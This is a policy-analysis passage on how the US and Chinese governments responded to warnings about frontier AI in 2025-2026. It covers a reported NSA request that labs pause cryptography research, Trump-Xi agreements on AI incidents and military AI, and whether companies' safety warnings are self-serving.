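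The phrase could cover several fears. White reports that Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, has warned that AI could threaten the Communist Party through cyberattacks and biased information. A government with that worry wants AI that obeys the state, and it might build more AI of its own to get it. When Amodei called for a slowdown, a foreign ministry spokesman accused American organisations of "fearmongering" and said China had no plans to slow down.

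China is also behind, by Trump's account, so a halt in American development would give it time to catch up. That gives Beijing a reason to praise restraint whatever it thinks of the danger. Xi's statements are therefore weak evidence that Beijing is above its cooperation threshold, and slightly better evidence that a proposal for talks would not offend him.

US President Biden and Chinese President Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents and on a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Before the next meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

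Bessent said afterwards that the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always take part in major military decisions that involve AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that this has "nothing to do with competition". The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control but no military agreement.

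Bessent's remark explains why such an agreement was possible. Like the 1963 hotline, the agreement leaves each side free to keep building. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in foreign data centres. Bessent called American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

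### The reported request to pause cryptography research

The US government may have asked AI companies to pause one kind of research. On 3 December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, the agency made the request weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate with it.

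VandeHei (2026) gives a similar account in the Axios article *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had stopped the work.

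The companies have not confirmed that they were asked. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security and consulted the government on what to disclose. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports and said it wasn't slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*).

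The existence of the request therefore rests on unnamed sources. If they are right, it differed from a pause in frontier development in almost every way that affected the earlier cases:

| | Reported cryptography request | Pause in frontier development |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Weaknesses that the companies had already found | Mostly systems that nobody has built |
| Work that would stop | One line of research at two or three companies | Training of all more capable systems |
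| Effect on rivalry with China | Keeps useful findings away from China | May let China catch up |
| Who has to cooperate | A few American companies | Every frontier developer, and probably China |

No one needed an estimate of extinction risk to make this request. The threat was to American secrets, and stopping the work would have helped the United States compete with China rather than pause the competition. It would show that officials can act quickly on a warning from AI companies, but not that they would accept losing ground to China to avoid a shared catastrophe.

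The NSA employs many of the world's best cryptographers, so it could judge the companies' findings for itself. A president has no agency with comparable authority on loss of control, and hears mainly from companies and academics who disagree with each other. This difference may be useful to people who want governments to take extinction risk seriously.

VandeHei also claims more broadly that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" before their release, but he names no models and gives no dates. If he is right, the government has been more cautious in private than Trump's speeches and the public record suggest. A company whose release was blocked could still train its next model and use it internally.

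By 8 December 2026, no government had publicly ordered a pause in frontier development, alone or with others.

### Are the companies' warnings self-serving?

Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", a term for an industry bending regulation to its own advantage. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI appear to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

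The critics have a good case. Testing and licensing are a much smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue than for a start-up. A slowdown that everyone observes also keeps the leading company ahead. A company that says its product might end the world is also telling people how powerful the product is. The companies that gave these warnings kept building, and Anthropic invited evaluators it had chosen while declining to give the British institute its newest model.

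Some facts don't fit the suspicion that the warnings are self-interested. A company that wanted to keep out small competitors would want rules that apply to them, but New York's RAISE Act covers only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei's proposed waiting period would fall first on the companies with the strongest models, including his own. Several of the people who gave warnings also had little to gain. Hinton no longer works for an AI company. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and accused both his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

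The charge that AI companies warn of danger out of self-interest is a much better reason not to let them write the rules than to think the danger is imaginary, since a company can profit from a true warning.

But leaders may still discount a warning if they are suspicious of it. Suppose an official puts the chance of catastrophe at 5%. If the official thinks companies are four times as likely to give this warning when the danger is real as when it isn't, hearing it should raise the estimate to about 17%. If they are only twice as likely, the estimate should rise to about 9.5%. If they would give the warning either way, it should stay at 5%. A resignation should therefore persuade more than a press release, because people are less likely to give up a well-paid job than to issue a statement over a danger they don't believe in.

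### Other explanations for what governments did

The incidents of 2026 help explain why Amodei called for a slowdown when he did, and perhaps why the United States and China agreed that September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. But incidents can't fully explain how governments acted. Governments held a summit and founded institutes in 2023 without any comparable incident, and Trump dismissed the danger just after a summer with many incidents.

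Public opinion does not explain the timing well. Polls found that most Americans wanted caution both before and after January 2025, but federal policy still reversed. Voters may have influenced Trump's change of tone, since he accepted guardrails around the time of the midterms and came out against robust regulation about two weeks after them. But by then he was also speaking to a different audience, at an international summit where he was resisting global rules.

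Industry pressure explains government policy better in 2025, when the administration gave AI companies much of what they wanted, than in 2026. In September 2026 the heads of four leading developers supported a slowdown, but the government didn't order one. If the administration had simply been doing what AI companies asked, it would have ordered one, unless it had concluded that the chief executives didn't mean it. Other businesses, including chipmakers and data-centre investors, had reasons to oppose a slowdown.

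Competition with China is the explanation that best fits the American refusals. Trump raised it when he dismissed the risk of extinction and again when he accepted guardrails, and Vance had raised it when asked about a pause. But China was a rival under Biden too, so the rivalry can't explain why policy changed in January 2025 unless the new administration cared more about winning. The explanation is also hard to test, because an American official who wanted faster growth, or who thought extinction was science fiction, would also find China a convenient reason to refuse a pause.
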